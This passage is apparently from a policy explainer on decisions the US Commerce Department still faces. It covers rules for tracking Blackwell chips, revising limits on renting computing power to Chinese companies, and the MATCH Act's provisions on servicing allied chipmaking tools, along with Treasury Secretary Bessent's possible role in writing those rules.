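### What Commerce would still have to decide

Under the ban on Blackwell sales, BIS would have little to decide beyond which chips the ban covers. Most of the other provisions would need new regulations. Commerce would have to choose between strong tracking methods, such as timing a chip's signed replies, and weaker ones, such as periodic counts. If the one-year schedule in the June House text survived, companies might not have to track chips until December 2027, when the Blackwell ban would have only six months left.

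BIS could also revise its limits on rentals. It is accepting comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the size of the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across linked data centers. A higher threshold would let Chinese companies rent larger clusters without a license. McCormick's language would prevent this only if it set its own threshold or limited BIS's power to change the threshold.

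The MATCH Act would require officials to list the restricted tools and factories, judge whether each ally's controls match American ones, and set a policy on servicing licenses. Earlier versions set no deadline for issuing rules on allied companies' machines. Unless the final text adds one, Commerce could let ASML continue servicing those machines well past the 150 days.

Commerce might not make these decisions alone. The Treasury Department was involved in the November rule, and in a PBS News segment, Bessent accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia chips from China. If the White House gave the Treasury a similar role in the new regulations, Bessent could shape rules he had called unnecessary.
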